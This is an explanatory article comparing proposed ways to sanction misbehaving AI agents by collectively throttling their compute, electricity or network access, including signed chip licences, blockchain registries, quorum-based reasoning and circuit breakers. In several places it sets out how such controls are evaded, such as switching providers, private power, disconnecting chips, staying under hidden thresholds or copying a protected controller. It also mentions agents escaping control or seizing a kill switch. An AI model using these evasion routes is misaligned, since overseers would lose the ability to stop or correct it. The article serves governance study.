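# Collective throttling of compute, energy and network access as a sanction on misbehaving AI agents

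## What it means to throttle an agent collectively

Collective throttling is a proposed penalty for AI agents that break rules. Several independent parties would together reduce the computing power, electricity or network access that the agent runs on, either temporarily or permanently. The idea comes from attempts to govern AI agents without a central authority, and it resembles older practices, such as merchants refusing to deal with a cheat, villages barring an overuser from a shared pasture, and networks refusing to carry a spammer's traffic. Nobody appears to operate such a scheme for AI agents today, but there are designs, a few formal models, and a good deal of experience with comparable penalties elsewhere.

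### Agents and what they run on

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act on its own through tools, accounts and networks. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which take a goal, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan with little human oversight. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An agent's operator is whoever runs it and pays for its resources, and its providers are those who supply them: the cloud company that rents out chips, the firm that sells access to the model, the electricity utility and the internet service provider. A company that runs an agent in its own data centre is both operator and provider, so it would have to penalise itself.

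An agent cannot act without compute, energy and network access, because every step it takes begins with a computation. Chips run the model, which takes in text and produces more text or a command to a tool. The chips need electricity, and instructions and commands travel over a network. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of chips as a policy instrument, notes in a footnote that whoever holds a chip could shut out its users by unplugging it from the network or the power supply, though providers generally use finer controls. A model on a local machine can keep computing without a network connection, but the agent can no longer log in, pay, send or publish anything. Agents seldom depend on one particular company's computing power, so an operator whose account is closed by one cloud company can try another, which is why there is interest in acting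 collectively.

Of the three resources, computing power ("compute" for short) has the most developed case behind it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rests that case largely on three properties. Compute is detectable: a cluster of 20,000 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and a data centre can cover several football fields. It is excludable, because the holder of a chip can keep others off it, and a chip that is busy for one user is not free for another. Data and algorithms lack this property; once somebody has published them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and nobody can recall them. And compute is quantifiable, since a regulator can count chips and compare their operations per second. (A fourth property, the small number of firms that can make advanced chips, bears more on which countries and companies get them than on penalising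 a single agent.)

That argument was about large clusters, and a deployed agent is much smaller. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) nevertheless extend it to agents, arguing that the tokens an agent consumes (the chunks of text by which model providers bill), its running time and its tool calls are also metered and excludable. This seems right for measurement and exclusion, because a provider's billing system already counts usage and a provider can close an account. The argument works poorly for detection, because one agent uses a tiny share of a shared data centre and cannot be identified in satellite images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it; the owner would have to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems. It also concedes that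 compute controls cannot reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of a small model. In 2024 an image generator could already run, slowly, on a phone. The case for controlling agents through compute is therefore strongest when they rent large models from identifiable companies, and it weakens as capable models shrink.

### Throttles, cut-offs and emergency shutdowns

Throttling an agent means reducing the rate at which it may use a resource. Online services routinely do this with rate limits, which cap the number of requests a customer can make per minute or per day. A cut-off reduces the rate to zero, and the same device can impose either. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a design in which a chip carries a digitally signed licence that a regulator renews periodically. Once the licence expires, the chip stops working or slows down.

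An emergency shutdown may use the same switch as a sanction, but its purpose is to stop a danger that is still unfolding. Nobody has to establish who was at fault, and a few minutes' delay may do more harm than a mistaken stop. A sanction is a response to an act that has already happened. Someone has to show that the agent did it, someone has to choose the size and length of the penalty, and the agent or its operator ought to have a chance to reply. A procedure built for one purpose will probably serve the other badly, because hearings are too slow for emergencies and a switch that anyone can throw without proof is easy to abuse.

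Chandra and colleagues propose a halt that is a "pause-and-review with due process". They reject an instantaneous kill switch, partly because people could manipulate one. Their design does not cover catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which a safety limit certified by outside evaluators overrides whatever the agent's stakeholders want. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions the danger that attackers, or a misaligned AI system, might gain control of a remote switch and disable computers that people rely on.

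### Deterrence and incapacitation

A penalty can prevent harm by deterrence or by incapacitation, and much of the dispute about throttling agents comes from confusing the two. Deterrence makes the expected loss from an act exceed the expected gain, while incapacitation removes the means to commit it, whatever the actor wants.

The economics of crime treats them with separate models, which Miceli (2009), in *Deterrence and Incapacitation Models of Criminal Punishment*, sets side by side. In the deterrence model a would-be offender commits the crime if

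g ≥ p(f + δs)

where g is the gain from the crime, p the probability of capture and conviction, f the fine, s the length of the prison term, and δ what each unit of prison time costs the offender. Suppose a crime does $500 of harm and the police catch half of those who commit it. A fine of $1,000 then has an expected cost of $500, and everyone who would gain less than that holds back. The threat does the work, and nobody has to be locked up.

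The incapacitation model compares the harm, h, that an offender already caught by the police would do per month at liberty with the cost, c, of holding him for a month, without explaining why he offends. Under this model, the state should hold him as long as h is larger than c. Miceli's example is the "three strikes" laws of many American states, which imprison certain repeat offenders for life and seem to him to rest mainly on this reasoning. For an AI agent, c would include the useful work that people lose while it sits idle.

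Prison both deters and incapacitates, so a fall in crime after longer sentences could come from either effect. In *Deterrence*, Nagin faults two generations of research on imprisonment for failing to separate the two. Kessler and Levitt got around this problem in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation* (1999) by studying California's Proposition 8, which added years to sentences that offenders would have served anyway. In the short run, those offenders would have been in prison even without the extra years, so any immediate drop in crime had to come from deterrence. In the first year, the crimes that the law covered fell by more than 10 per cent relative to similar crimes that it did not cover. After three years, the gap was roughly 20 to 40 per cent. Kessler and Levitt describe a large deterrent effect, while Miceli interprets the later, larger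 fall as a sign that incapacitation had begun to contribute.

The same slide from deterrence to incapacitation occurs in writing about agents. *httpi*, a forum post, proposes an internet protocol that would give every user one identity and one rate limit across all services, and let automatic courts lower the limit of anyone who misbehaved. It answers the objection that a badly trained AI does not care about fines by arguing that the AI does not need to care. A fine leaves less money for compute, and an owner whose limit is zero is in effect confined to a sandbox, a closed space with no access to anything outside. This is correct about a limit of zero, but it relies on incapacitation instead of deterrence, which changes how large the fine must be. A fine meant to deter must outweigh the expected gain from the breach, while one meant to incapacitate must leave the agent unable to buy the compute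 it needs, so a fine it can pay out of a week's earnings is too small.

Incapacitation has two further limits. It begins only after somebody detects a first breach, so an agent that ignores threats can commit at least one breach before it is throttled. A partial throttle also restricts only actions that take a lot of computing. An agent at half speed will summarise half as many documents in a day, but it can still send a fraudulent payment.

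Deterrence works only on someone who weighs the consequences. Kolt doubts that AI agents do so by default, but the operator pays the bills and may well do so. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions reducing an actor's compute as a penalty for past violations. It also discusses chips that cannot run a prohibited workload, which would remove the ability to commit a violation rather than just the incentive, but it calls this approach highly speculative.

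### Who decides and who applies

"Collective" can mean that many parties decide on a sanction, or that many parties apply it. A scheme can be collective in one sense but not the other. The term does not mean punishing a whole group for what one member did.

*Resourced Authority* describes a design in which many people decide whether an agent may run and a single compute licence enforces their decision. Verified people with a stake in the agent put up contributions for or against letting it run. A formula weighs the two sides, and the result goes into the signed licence, which names the model and fixes a budget and an expiry date. When the budget runs out, the hardware halts the agent. Because this one licence is enough to stop the agent, no cloud company has to join a boycott. However, the design concentrates power at the end of the process. Chandra and colleagues say that whoever holds the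 key that signs the licences is the governing authority, however many people took part in the vote.

In the opposite case, one body decides on the sanction and many others apply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a regulator could limit how much compute a customer may use and leave cloud companies to enforce the limit, much as companies now take illegal online drug markets offline when the law requires it. On this view, the companies should not make the decision themselves because they earn money from every customer they keep. Only the enforcement is collective, and any company that keeps serving the sanctioned customer weakens it. Doing so becomes more profitable as more of that company's competitors comply.

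*httpi* makes both the decision to throttle and its enforcement collective. Several independent AI systems bet on what a human judge would decide, the most likely answer usually becomes the verdict, and every service on the protocol then applies the lowered limit. Such a scheme is vulnerable at both stages, because someone may pack the panel that decides and services outside the protocol may ignore the verdict.

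### Six tasks and an example

A commenter under the post complained that it assumed away three hard things: reliable identity, perfect adjudication, and punishment without side effects. The author answered with existing tools for the first two, a passport-based proof of identity and the online arbitration service Kleros, and offered none for the third. The complaint is a useful start on a list of what any scheme has to do, though the list needs to be longer:

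1. Choose which resource to withdraw, knowing what else depends on it.
2. Tie the harmful act to a particular agent and to an operator who cannot simply reappear under another name.
3. Decide that the act broke a rule and that a sanction is due.
4. Set how deep the throttle goes and how long it lasts.
5. Get the providers to apply it, including those that would rather keep the customer.
6. Check whether harmful acts become rarer, and whether fear of the sanction or loss of means explains the change.

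A failure at any of the first five can undo the rest. An otherwise sound verdict is useless if it is against the wrong agent, and so is a well-chosen penalty if only half the providers apply it. The sixth is easy to neglect, but without it nobody can tell whether a sanction works.

An invented case illustrates these tasks with numbers. An agent brings in $1,500 a day for its operator and spends $1,000 of that on compute, leaving the operator $500. It buys the compute in equal parts from ten providers, so each earns $100 a day from the agent. An opportunity then arises to make $3,000 by breaking a rule. There is a 0.3 probability that someone catches the breach and the agent is sanctioned; otherwise nothing happens. The case does not specify how long the sanction lasts, how many of the providers take part, or how quickly the agent's income falls as its compute does.

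## Existing designs, from identity to penalty

*httpi* at least sketches a way to do most of these six tasks, so it is a useful first design to apply to the invented agent. It asks readers to overlook the details, which anyone could adjust, and to judge the general principle that agents that behave should get more compute and agents that misbehave should get less. But most of the difficulties are in the details, and other designs handle some of them differently.

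### One identity and one limit

Https encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and checks a certificate proving the site's identity, but it doesn't prove the visitor's identity to the site. The site can require a login, but every service keeps its own accounts, so a ban from one doesn't apply at the others. Under httpi, visitors would also have to prove their identity, through a layer shared by all services. Each identity would be either a human or a business, and the protocol treats a business as a weighted list of its shareholders.

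Each human gets a free rate limit. A business must pay a deposit to get one, and anyone can raise their limit by depositing more. The deposit also gives a court something to confiscate. The author expects some people to sell their identities and thieves to steal others, but the small free limit reduces the damage a buyer or thief can do. The protocol could also pay a small reward to anyone who proves that they hold somebody else's private key, the secret code that controls an identity. This would expose leaks quickly, so the owner could change the key.

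Although the post describes cutting compute, the limit counts requests to online services, so it restricts network access. An operator loses compute only if it rents from a provider that also enforces the limit, or if a fine leaves it short of money. An operator with its own chips could keep computing at full speed. It is also unclear who would count each operator's requests. To protect privacy, the post relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove one fact ("I have this rate limit") without revealing anything else. Proving how much of the limit has been used at other services is harder, and the post does not address it.

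Both sides of every exchange sign their messages and keep logs for a few days. The victim of a breach sends the signed logs to an automatic court, which notifies the other side and gives it time to submit its own logs. The court applies a short constitution in plain English, whose one sample rule is "do not cause human pain". The AI panel settles most cases, but human judges decide some, and they are more likely to decide serious ones. A verdict against the accused lowers its limit or takes its deposit. If the logs show a real crime, the court reveals the identities, and the people behind them face their own country's law.

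Suppose the invented agent makes its $3,000 by defrauding a shop that uses the protocol. The shop holds messages that the operator signed and so cannot disown. If the shop files a case within a few days and wins, all ten providers see the same lowered limit without having to judge the case or consult each other, which is the design's main attraction. But if the fraud surfaces a month later, there may be no logs left. The post also has no scale linking the severity of a breach to the depth or length of the throttle.

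A penalty against a business passes to the humans who own it and to their other businesses, so nobody can escape by founding a new company. This makes sense when one person owns the company. But a large listed company has many thousands of shareholders, most of whom have no say in how it runs its agents. They would hardly notice a penalty divided in proportion to their holdings, and applying the full penalty to each of them would throttle thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The weights in the shareholder list suggest a proportional rule, but the author does not state one.

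It can also be hard to decide whose identity an agent acts under. The author's rule is that an AI uses the user's identity when it runs on a person's computer, and the company's when it runs on a company's server. In the author's example, a user gives a legitimate instruction to Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and the agent makes the user's computer call and hack another service. The call carries the user's identity, so the service takes the user to court. The user submits logs showing that the instruction was within the rules, and the fine or lower limit falls on Claude instead. But a lower limit for Claude would also slow down its other customers, who had no part in the breach. The rule also fits badly when an operator rents its servers, as the invented operator does, because taken literally it would make the cloud company answer for its customers' agents.

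The commenter who raised the problems of identity, adjudication and side effects also asked which human, agency or AI would do the checking, judging and enforcing. The author replied that no internet protocol relies on clients wanting to comply, because a client that ignores the protocol gets no service. This is correct about access, but it does not show that the existing tools are ready. The author's example of passport-based identity in use is a token sale by the crypto project Aztec, where the check controlled entry to that one sale. Under httpi, the same identity would have to carry limits, deposits and verdicts from service to service for years. The author also did not say who would pay the judges.

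A commenter on the post also objected that courts punish only a tiny fraction of human misbehaviour, and that the world has stayed safe from humans mainly because few of them are powerful enough to destroy it. The author replied that greater power calls for more identification and logging around whatever could do the most damage. That helps in deciding where to put the checks, but is no use if the first breach is irreversible.

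The paper predicts that malicious agents would first attack services outside the protocol, which would push those services to join. This pressure would be weak early on, when few people would have an identity and a service that required one would turn away most of its customers along with the attackers.

### Certificates and deposits

Under httpi the record belongs to a human or a business. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) attaches it to the agent itself. The paper proposes ETHOS, a global register of agents on a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep jointly and none can rewrite alone. Each agent has a digital identity that holds its audit results and its place in one of four risk tiers. The framework requires only self-certification in the lowest tier and bans agents in the highest. When an agent meets benchmarks for bias,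 privacy or transparency, certifying bodies also issue it "soulbound tokens", which are certificates it cannot transfer.

Services called oracles copy outside information, such as performance logs, user feedback and sensor readings, onto the blockchain. Validators check each report against other sources, and a majority must approve it. Smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that act automatically when set conditions are met, then compare the data with the benchmarks. If a contract detects a breach, it flags or revokes the agent's certificate, which bars further deployment until someone corrects the fault. A contract might also fine the agent, restrict its access to data, freeze its deployment or revoke its developer's credentials.

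Validators in ETHOS post a stake and lose tokens if they approve false data, a penalty called slashing. This encourages validators to report honestly but does not punish the agents they report on, which post no stake. Chaffer and colleagues suggest compensating victims through mandatory insurance for riskier agents, with lower premiums for safer ones.

Automatic contracts can decide against an agent, and so can a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose votes a blockchain records and carries out. Developers, regulators, ethicists and users vote in the DAO, and the votes of those with relevant expertise or a good reputation may count for more. Disputes go to verifiers chosen for their reputation, who examine the agent's record before a contract carries out the result. It is unclear whose decision would prevail if the contracts, the DAO and the verifiers disagreed.

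In an example from Chaffer and colleagues, an agent coordinating humanitarian relief sends supplies to large cities, where delivery is cheap, and neglects communities that are harder to reach. The blockchain can establish what the agent did and which data it used, but not whether it acted wrongly, because that is a question about fairness.

Enforcement is another gap, because a smart contract can change an entry in a ledger but cannot switch off somebody's server. Losing its certificate would affect the invented agent only if its ten providers checked the register and refused to serve uncertified agents. Chaffer and colleagues concede that adoption may be fragmented and that the framework is untested. They suggest pilot programmes in a particular industry, such as finance.

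A later proposal, *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025), also uses financial trading as its main example, but it does make the agent post a stake. Its "Agentbound Tokens" serve as both identity and collateral. To receive live data from a stock exchange, a trading agent might lock up a token certifying that it follows market rules. If it manipulated the market, it would lose part of its stake, and a repeat offence would put it on a blacklist temporarily. Minor violations would lower its reputation and restrict the tasks it could take on, while major ones would lead to full revocation and compulsory retraining. The penalties are graduated, but Chaffer gives no amounts or durations and calls the framework "purely theoretical".

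The judges are validator DAOs made up of humans and highly rated AI agents, who stake their own tokens and face steep penalties for corruption. When an agent could lose a large stake over a contested decision, a panel of human validators can review the case. Humans can also override an automatic penalty in rare cases. This safeguard is more developed than httpi's occasional human judge because it takes into account how much the agent could lose and whether the decision is contested.

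Here an agent risks losing access to data and tasks, so a sanction works only where the supplier requires the token. A stock exchange might well require it, because it already controls who receives its live data. A seller of general computing power has less reason to require it.

The stake is also hard to value. A cash deposit has an obvious value, but a certificate that cannot be transferred is worth only the access it gives. Losing it would therefore be a serious loss to an agent that expected to trade for years, but almost no loss to one about to stop trading. Chaffer also raises the possibility that a logistics agent could lease its safety certificate to a delivery fleet and remain liable for the fleet's conduct. Leasing would give the certificate a price, but the certificate would no longer show that the agent driving had passed any test.

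In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler arrangement in which an agent would place a bond in escrow before accepting any task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond, which has a clear value, goes to an insurance pool or to the injured party. This arrangement relies heavily on the overseer. Tomašev and colleagues also propose AI judges to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract, and warn that these judges need protection against manipulation. They want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly.

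### Refusing to take part

All of these penalties take something away from an agent that could otherwise operate alone. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel describes a network in which an agent can't use its most powerful abilities without the rest of the network. Goertzel and his colleagues at SingularityNET are building Hyperon, an AI framework that can run across many computers without a central owner. He presents the dependence as protection against someone copying a piece of such a network, removing its beneficial goals and using the copy for their own ends.

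Goertzel's solution concerns what he calls inference control, the part of the system that chooses the next step in a chain of reasoning. A logic engine has a vast number of possible next steps at any moment and must learn from long experience which are worth taking. Goertzel would split what it has learned into shares that reveal nothing on their own and spread them over the network's many computers, or nodes. When an agent on one node needs guidance, the others perform a secure multiparty computation, in which they work out a result together without showing one another their inputs. The agent receives only the next action, such as fetching a certain premise, consulting a larger group of nodes or refusing the task. No machine ever holds the complete controller, so nobody can steal it by copying a single file.

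The number of nodes required rises with the stakes. A routine question might need no group, while one combining biology, chemistry and security could require a minimum number of reputable nodes from each field, plus independent validators and a governance quorum.

If enough nodes refuse to take part, the computation cannot run, so refusal works as a cut-off whether or not anyone intends it as a punishment. Suppose 100 nodes hold shares and any 67 of them can produce the next step. If 33 refuse, the other 67 can still produce it, but a 34th refusal stops the computation. In general, if any t of n nodes can run a step, stopping it takes n − t + 1 refusals.

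A boycott by the invented agent's ten cloud providers has to be almost unanimous, because a single defector with enough spare capacity can undo it. In the quorum design a minority is enough, because the nodes that keep cooperating cannot make up for those that have stopped. But 34 nodes could also block an agent that had done nothing wrong, or demand payment for their cooperation. Lowering the threshold makes this harder, but it also lets a smaller coalition use a dangerous ability.

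Goertzel adds a condition he calls "essential laterality", meaning that the reasoning itself should fail when enough of the right nodes are absent. His definition, read literally, makes it fail when even one essential node is missing. Any essential node could then stop the reasoning by going offline, and an ordinary power failure could have the same effect as a sanction.

Encrypted computation takes a lot of computing power, so Goertzel keeps most reasoning outside the protected layer and uses the quorum only for a small set of high-value decisions. An agent cut off by the network could therefore still do ordinary work, and could probably still commit a $3,000 fraud. This makes the design better suited to withholding abilities that could cause a catastrophe than to punishing everyday misconduct.

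Goertzel regards imitation as the main remaining attack. Someone who watched the network's outputs for long enough could train a substitute controller and no longer need the quorum. This is easier early on, before the network has accumulated much protected experience. Someone who created enough false nodes could also supply their own quorum, and even an honest quorum may agree to a bad request. Goertzel has published a first draft of the mathematics, and his team is still debugging and scaling up the infrastructure.

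The companion essay, Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, provides the case for withholding cooperation rather than compute. Goertzel argues that advanced AI will be able to run on scattered, ordinary hardware, which would leave governments no giant installation to monitor and no obvious chokepoint. If he is right, whoever governs the network has power over the agent. He admits that the governance problem is unsolved, and that the largest token holders can capture a system with stake-based voting.

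### Penalties and circuit breakers in an agent market

Tomašev and colleagues also start from a network of agents, but they would govern it as a market. They argue that general intelligence might first emerge from many narrower agents that buy and combine one another's skills, in which case checking each agent separately would miss the danger. They place these agents in a "sandbox economy", which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) defines as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. Its "permeability" is how much the sandbox and the human economy can affect each other. Every agent that enters, and any agent it creates, needs a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner.

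Some of the controls work through prices and require no finding of fault. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee that rises with the redundancy of what it adds, because near-duplicates make searches worse and more expensive for everyone else. A small tax on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding others with requests.

The market treats an agent that breaches trust much more harshly, revoking its credentials, freezing its stake and flagging its entire transaction history for investigation. Since trading requires credentials, the agent loses access to the whole market at once. Tomašev and colleagues want this response to be rapid and automatic, and do not describe a lighter version for a first or minor offence.

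Their scheme includes gradual throttling, but as a circuit breaker, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too sharply. In the agent market, the trigger might be a jump in transactions between agents, a group of agents monopolising resources, or a burst of newly created tools. The system could respond by raising transaction costs or limiting particular agents' request rates. In extreme cases, it would pause all non-essential activity until analysts had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A sudden leap in capability could also lead to quarantine and strict resource quotas.

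This design throttles agents when conditions are dangerous and penalizes misconduct by taking away money and standing. This separates emergency measures from sanctions, but throttling will sometimes temporarily slow or stop innocent agents, and Tomašev and colleagues call for safe ways to resume work after an unwarranted interruption.

Circuit breakers and penalties also need different rules about secrecy. Tomašev and colleagues want triggers to change and stay hidden, because they expect agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold. Hidden triggers are reasonable for a circuit breaker but would be a poor basis for a penalty, because an operator cannot make its agent obey a limit the operator is not allowed to know.

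In this market, automated monitors react first, and several independent bodies of trained humans have the authority to investigate and intervene. The agents do not vote on sanctions, which avoids the problem of packed votes but requires a central enforcement system. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a collective of AI agents, might capture that system and disable it or use it as a weapon. They also want international rules that leave no safe havens, partly because an agent that loses its place in the market may still have customers and computing power elsewhere. They describe many of their measures as not yet fully developed.

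These designs give the most detail on penalties that somebody can impose by changing a record, such as confiscating a deposit or revoking a certificate. They give less detail on how to get an outside company to stop selling computing power, and none includes cutting off electricity. The compute licence that Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme propose comes closer to controlling the hardware, but it relies on a single key.

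| Design | What the agent or operator loses | Who bears the loss | Who decides | Who applies it | Specified | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *httpi* | Requests to all services; deposit | A human or business, its owners and their other businesses | AI panel, sometimes human judges | Every service on the protocol | Identity, signed logs, notice and reply | Size and length of penalty; who counts requests; rented servers |
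| ETHOS (Chaffer and colleagues) | Certificate, deployment, data access; fines | Agent and developer; validators lose stakes for false reports | Smart contracts, DAO votes, verifiers | Smart contracts | Risk tiers; how evidence reaches the register | Why providers would obey; which decision prevails |
| Agentbound Tokens (Chaffer) | Staked tokens; access to data and tasks | Agent | Validator DAOs; human panel on review | Smart contracts and suppliers that demand the token | Ladder of penalties; human review | Value of the stake; amounts and durations |
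| Quorum design (Goertzel) | Protected reasoning ability | Any agent that needs the network's help | Participating nodes and governance quorum | The same nodes, by refusing | Cryptographic method | Thresholds; grounds for refusal; use as a penalty |
| Agent market (Tomašev and colleagues) | Credentials and stake for misconduct; request rate and resources in an emergency | Single agents, groups or whole sub-markets | Automated monitors, AI overseers, human overseers | Market infrastructure | Types of trigger; tiers of circuit breaker | Threshold values; lighter penalties; reach outside the market |

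## Choosing what to withdraw: compute, electricity or network access

An operator usually relies on several companies to run its agent, so there are at least six places to throttle it. The company that runs the model can refuse the agent's requests, and the cloud company can take back the chips. If the chips need a licence, the issuer can decline to renew it. An electricity company can disconnect the building, an internet provider can block the traffic, and the services the agent uses can cancel its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to log in and pay).

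| What to withdraw | Who holds the switch | Smallest unit | Speed | Restoring it | Ways round it | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Model company | One request or job | Seconds to minutes | Immediate | Another model, or a private copy | The agent's customers |
| Rented compute | Cloud company | One customer's machines | Minutes | Quick, if the data survive | Another cloud company | Anything else on the same account |
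| Chip licence | Holder of the signing key | One chip or licensed workload | When the budget or term runs out | A new licence | Chips that need no licence | Others sharing the chip |
| Site electricity | Utility or grid operator | One building | Minutes to hours | Slow, with possible damage | Generators, batteries, other sites | Every tenant |
| Network route | Internet provider, or owner of a private network | One address or connection | Minutes | Quick | Another address or route | Others using the same address |
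| Credentials | Each service that issued them | One account or permission | Seconds in principle, sometimes years in practice | New credentials | Other accounts, including stolen ones | People and programs using the same login |

### Model access and rented compute

Model access can be withdrawn in the smallest increments. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells businesses an "Agent Kill Switch" for their agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a company's entire account. A model company can also lower an agent's rate limit, but not if the operator runs its own copy of an openly published model.

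That operator still needs chips, and if it rents them, the cloud company can withdraw them without affecting other customers' machines. Any harm to bystanders usually falls on people who rely on the same account. A small firm may run its website and payroll on the same account as its agent, so closing the whole account does much more damage than shutting down only the agent's machines.

Both measures are easy to get around. If one of the hypothetical agent's ten providers closes its account, the agent loses a tenth of its compute, worth $100 a day. Its operator can replace that by buying about $11 more a day from each of the other nine, and the agent returns to full speed as soon as the new machines start.

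### How a compute licence works

A compute licence would restrict the chip itself, whichever company owned it. The issuer writes a file that sets a computing budget and an expiry date, and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one. Before starting work, the chip checks the licence, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file. The chip then subtracts the computing it does from the budget, and stops or slows down when the budget runs out or the licence expires.

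Chandra and colleagues point out that the chip can enforce such a licence without network contact, so the operator cannot evade it by disconnecting the chip. The chip needs a memory that survives a restart, or the operator could use the same budget twice, and a clock that the operator cannot turn back.

The licence can include a hard cap. In the model that Chandra and colleagues propose, once the agent's stakeholders have voted to let it run, the amount of compute released is

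β = min(Γ, ρ)

where ρ is the amount that their support would release and Γ is the certified safety limit that overrides it. There is also a floor, h⁰, which is the least compute the agent needs to run at all. A licence can slow the agent only between these two limits. If the invented agent needed at least $400 of its $1,000 a day, the licence could throttle it to 40 per cent, and anything lower would be a cut-off.

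A chip would accept a licence signed with a stolen key. The issuer could reduce this risk by splitting the key among several bodies, but a minority of them could then block renewals, as in Goertzel's quorum design.

Local checking also has a drawback, because the issuer cannot recall a licence it has already granted. With 30-day licences and a breach at a random moment, the invented agent would keep running for another 15 days on average and use about $15,000 worth of compute. Daily licences would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but a day-long outage at the issuer would then stop every chip that depended on it. A chip could check online for cancelled licences, but an operator could prevent this by disconnecting the chip, unless it were designed to stop working offline.

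A licence covers a whole chip, and a chip in a shared data centre may answer requests from many customers, so refusing to license it would affect all of them. Workload attestation, which gives cryptographic evidence of which model ran and how much computing it used, narrows the sanction to one model. But many agents may use the same model, so the cloud company would also have to meter each customer separately, and the scheme would again depend on the company's own records.

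As of late 2026, this hardware is still at an early stage. Chandra and colleagues describe offline licences, programmable on-chip controls and workload attestation as prototypes. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips with an "operating license" in 2024. According to Axios, CNAS thinks versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. CNAS also suggests that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all such chips. Older chips without it would keep working for as long as they lasted.

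The chip company Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September 2026. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes it as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. This is useful to whoever runs the machines, but it differs from a licence that an outsider can refuse to renew.

### Cutting the electricity

An electricity company supplies a data centre as a single customer, so it can't cut off one agent without cutting off the whole site. Suppose an agent runs on eight accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, which together draw about 10 kilowatts. If the site draws 100 megawatts (100,000 kilowatts), the agent uses 0.01 per cent of the power, and disconnecting the site would also stop the equivalent of 9,999 other workloads of the same size.

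The ratio is even worse for an agent with several suppliers. If an accelerator rents for about $50 a day, the hypothetical agent's $1,000 pays for 20 of them, two at each of ten providers, which together draw about 25 kilowatts. If each provider uses a separate 100-megawatt site, the authorities would have to disconnect 1,000 megawatts to stop the agent, 40,000 times what it uses.

Reducing a site's electricity supply instead of cutting it off doesn't solve the problem, because the site's owner decides what to switch off. A 1 per cent reduction at one site is 100 times what the eight-accelerator agent draws, but the owner may well leave the agent running. The owner could switch off only the agent's server, but could just as easily close the customer's account without any reduction in electricity.

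The case for energy controls therefore rests on large facilities, not individual agents. People can copy a model and smuggle chips, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to move. It needs land, transformers, a grid connection and permits, and each gives a government a chance to ask who will use the site and how to shut it down. A manual switch may also still work when an intruder or a faulty AI system has disabled the software controls, provided the switch is separate from the software. The Triton malware, for example, targeted industrial safety systems and could have prevented dangerous equipment from shutting down.

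Utilities can already throttle the electricity supply to some computing as part of ordinary commercial practice. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, has a special tariff for businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of cryptocurrency equipment. On two hours' notice, it can make these customers cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year, or only about 3.4 per cent of the time. A customer who applies for a connection for another stated use faces different charges if Hydro-Québec discovers blockchain computing there within five years.

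Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to 1,000 megawatts at critical times, and Kazakhstan's state electricity company cut off cryptocurrency miners when the grid was under strain. In Texas in February 2021, the grid operator ERCOT made a much larger and less selective cut, disconnecting about 10,500 megawatts of demand at the worst point to keep the system from failing. These measures show that an electricity company can interrupt computing, but they all protected a grid or saved money, and none required proof that a customer had misbehaved.

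A government could also withhold new capacity without cutting existing supply. Ireland requires new data centres to provide new electricity generation, and Singapore allocates capacity through a competition in which greener projects can win more. Either country could add a condition about AI safety. Refusing an expansion is a gentler penalty than disconnection because it would not harm existing tenants. But it would take months or years to have an effect, and it would not affect an operator that rents a few servers.

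Private generation is the most obvious way around an electricity cut. A site with gas turbines, batteries or a dedicated power station can keep running after the utility disconnects it, and even ordinary backup generators may run long enough for the agent to be moved elsewhere. An effective order would therefore have to cover the site's own power as well as the grid. Operators can also evade a cut by splitting their work among sites, describing AI work as ordinary cloud computing or moving to another country.

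The harm to co-tenants may go beyond lost business, since a data centre may serve hospitals, banks, telephone networks and emergency services. A sudden cut can also damage equipment or destroy evidence of what the agent did. A register of which workloads can wait would reduce these risks. For instance, training a new model can usually stop for a few hours, while a model that answers a hospital's requests may not be able to. Such a register would take time to build and would reveal sensitive information about customers.

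Cutting electricity makes more sense when the operator owns the data centre and is its only tenant, because no cloud company can close the account and no other tenant would be harmed. The utility may then be one of the few outsiders with any control. Even so, cutting power to a whole data centre suits an emergency better than a penalty. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out three levels of response to AI systems that deliberately escape human control. The lowest uses closer monitoring and targeted isolation, and the middle one closes networks and denies computing power. Power shutdowns belong to the highest level, where governments would accept catastrophic side effects to prevent an existential disaster, so they would be far out of proportion to a $3,000 fraud.

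### Network routes and credentials

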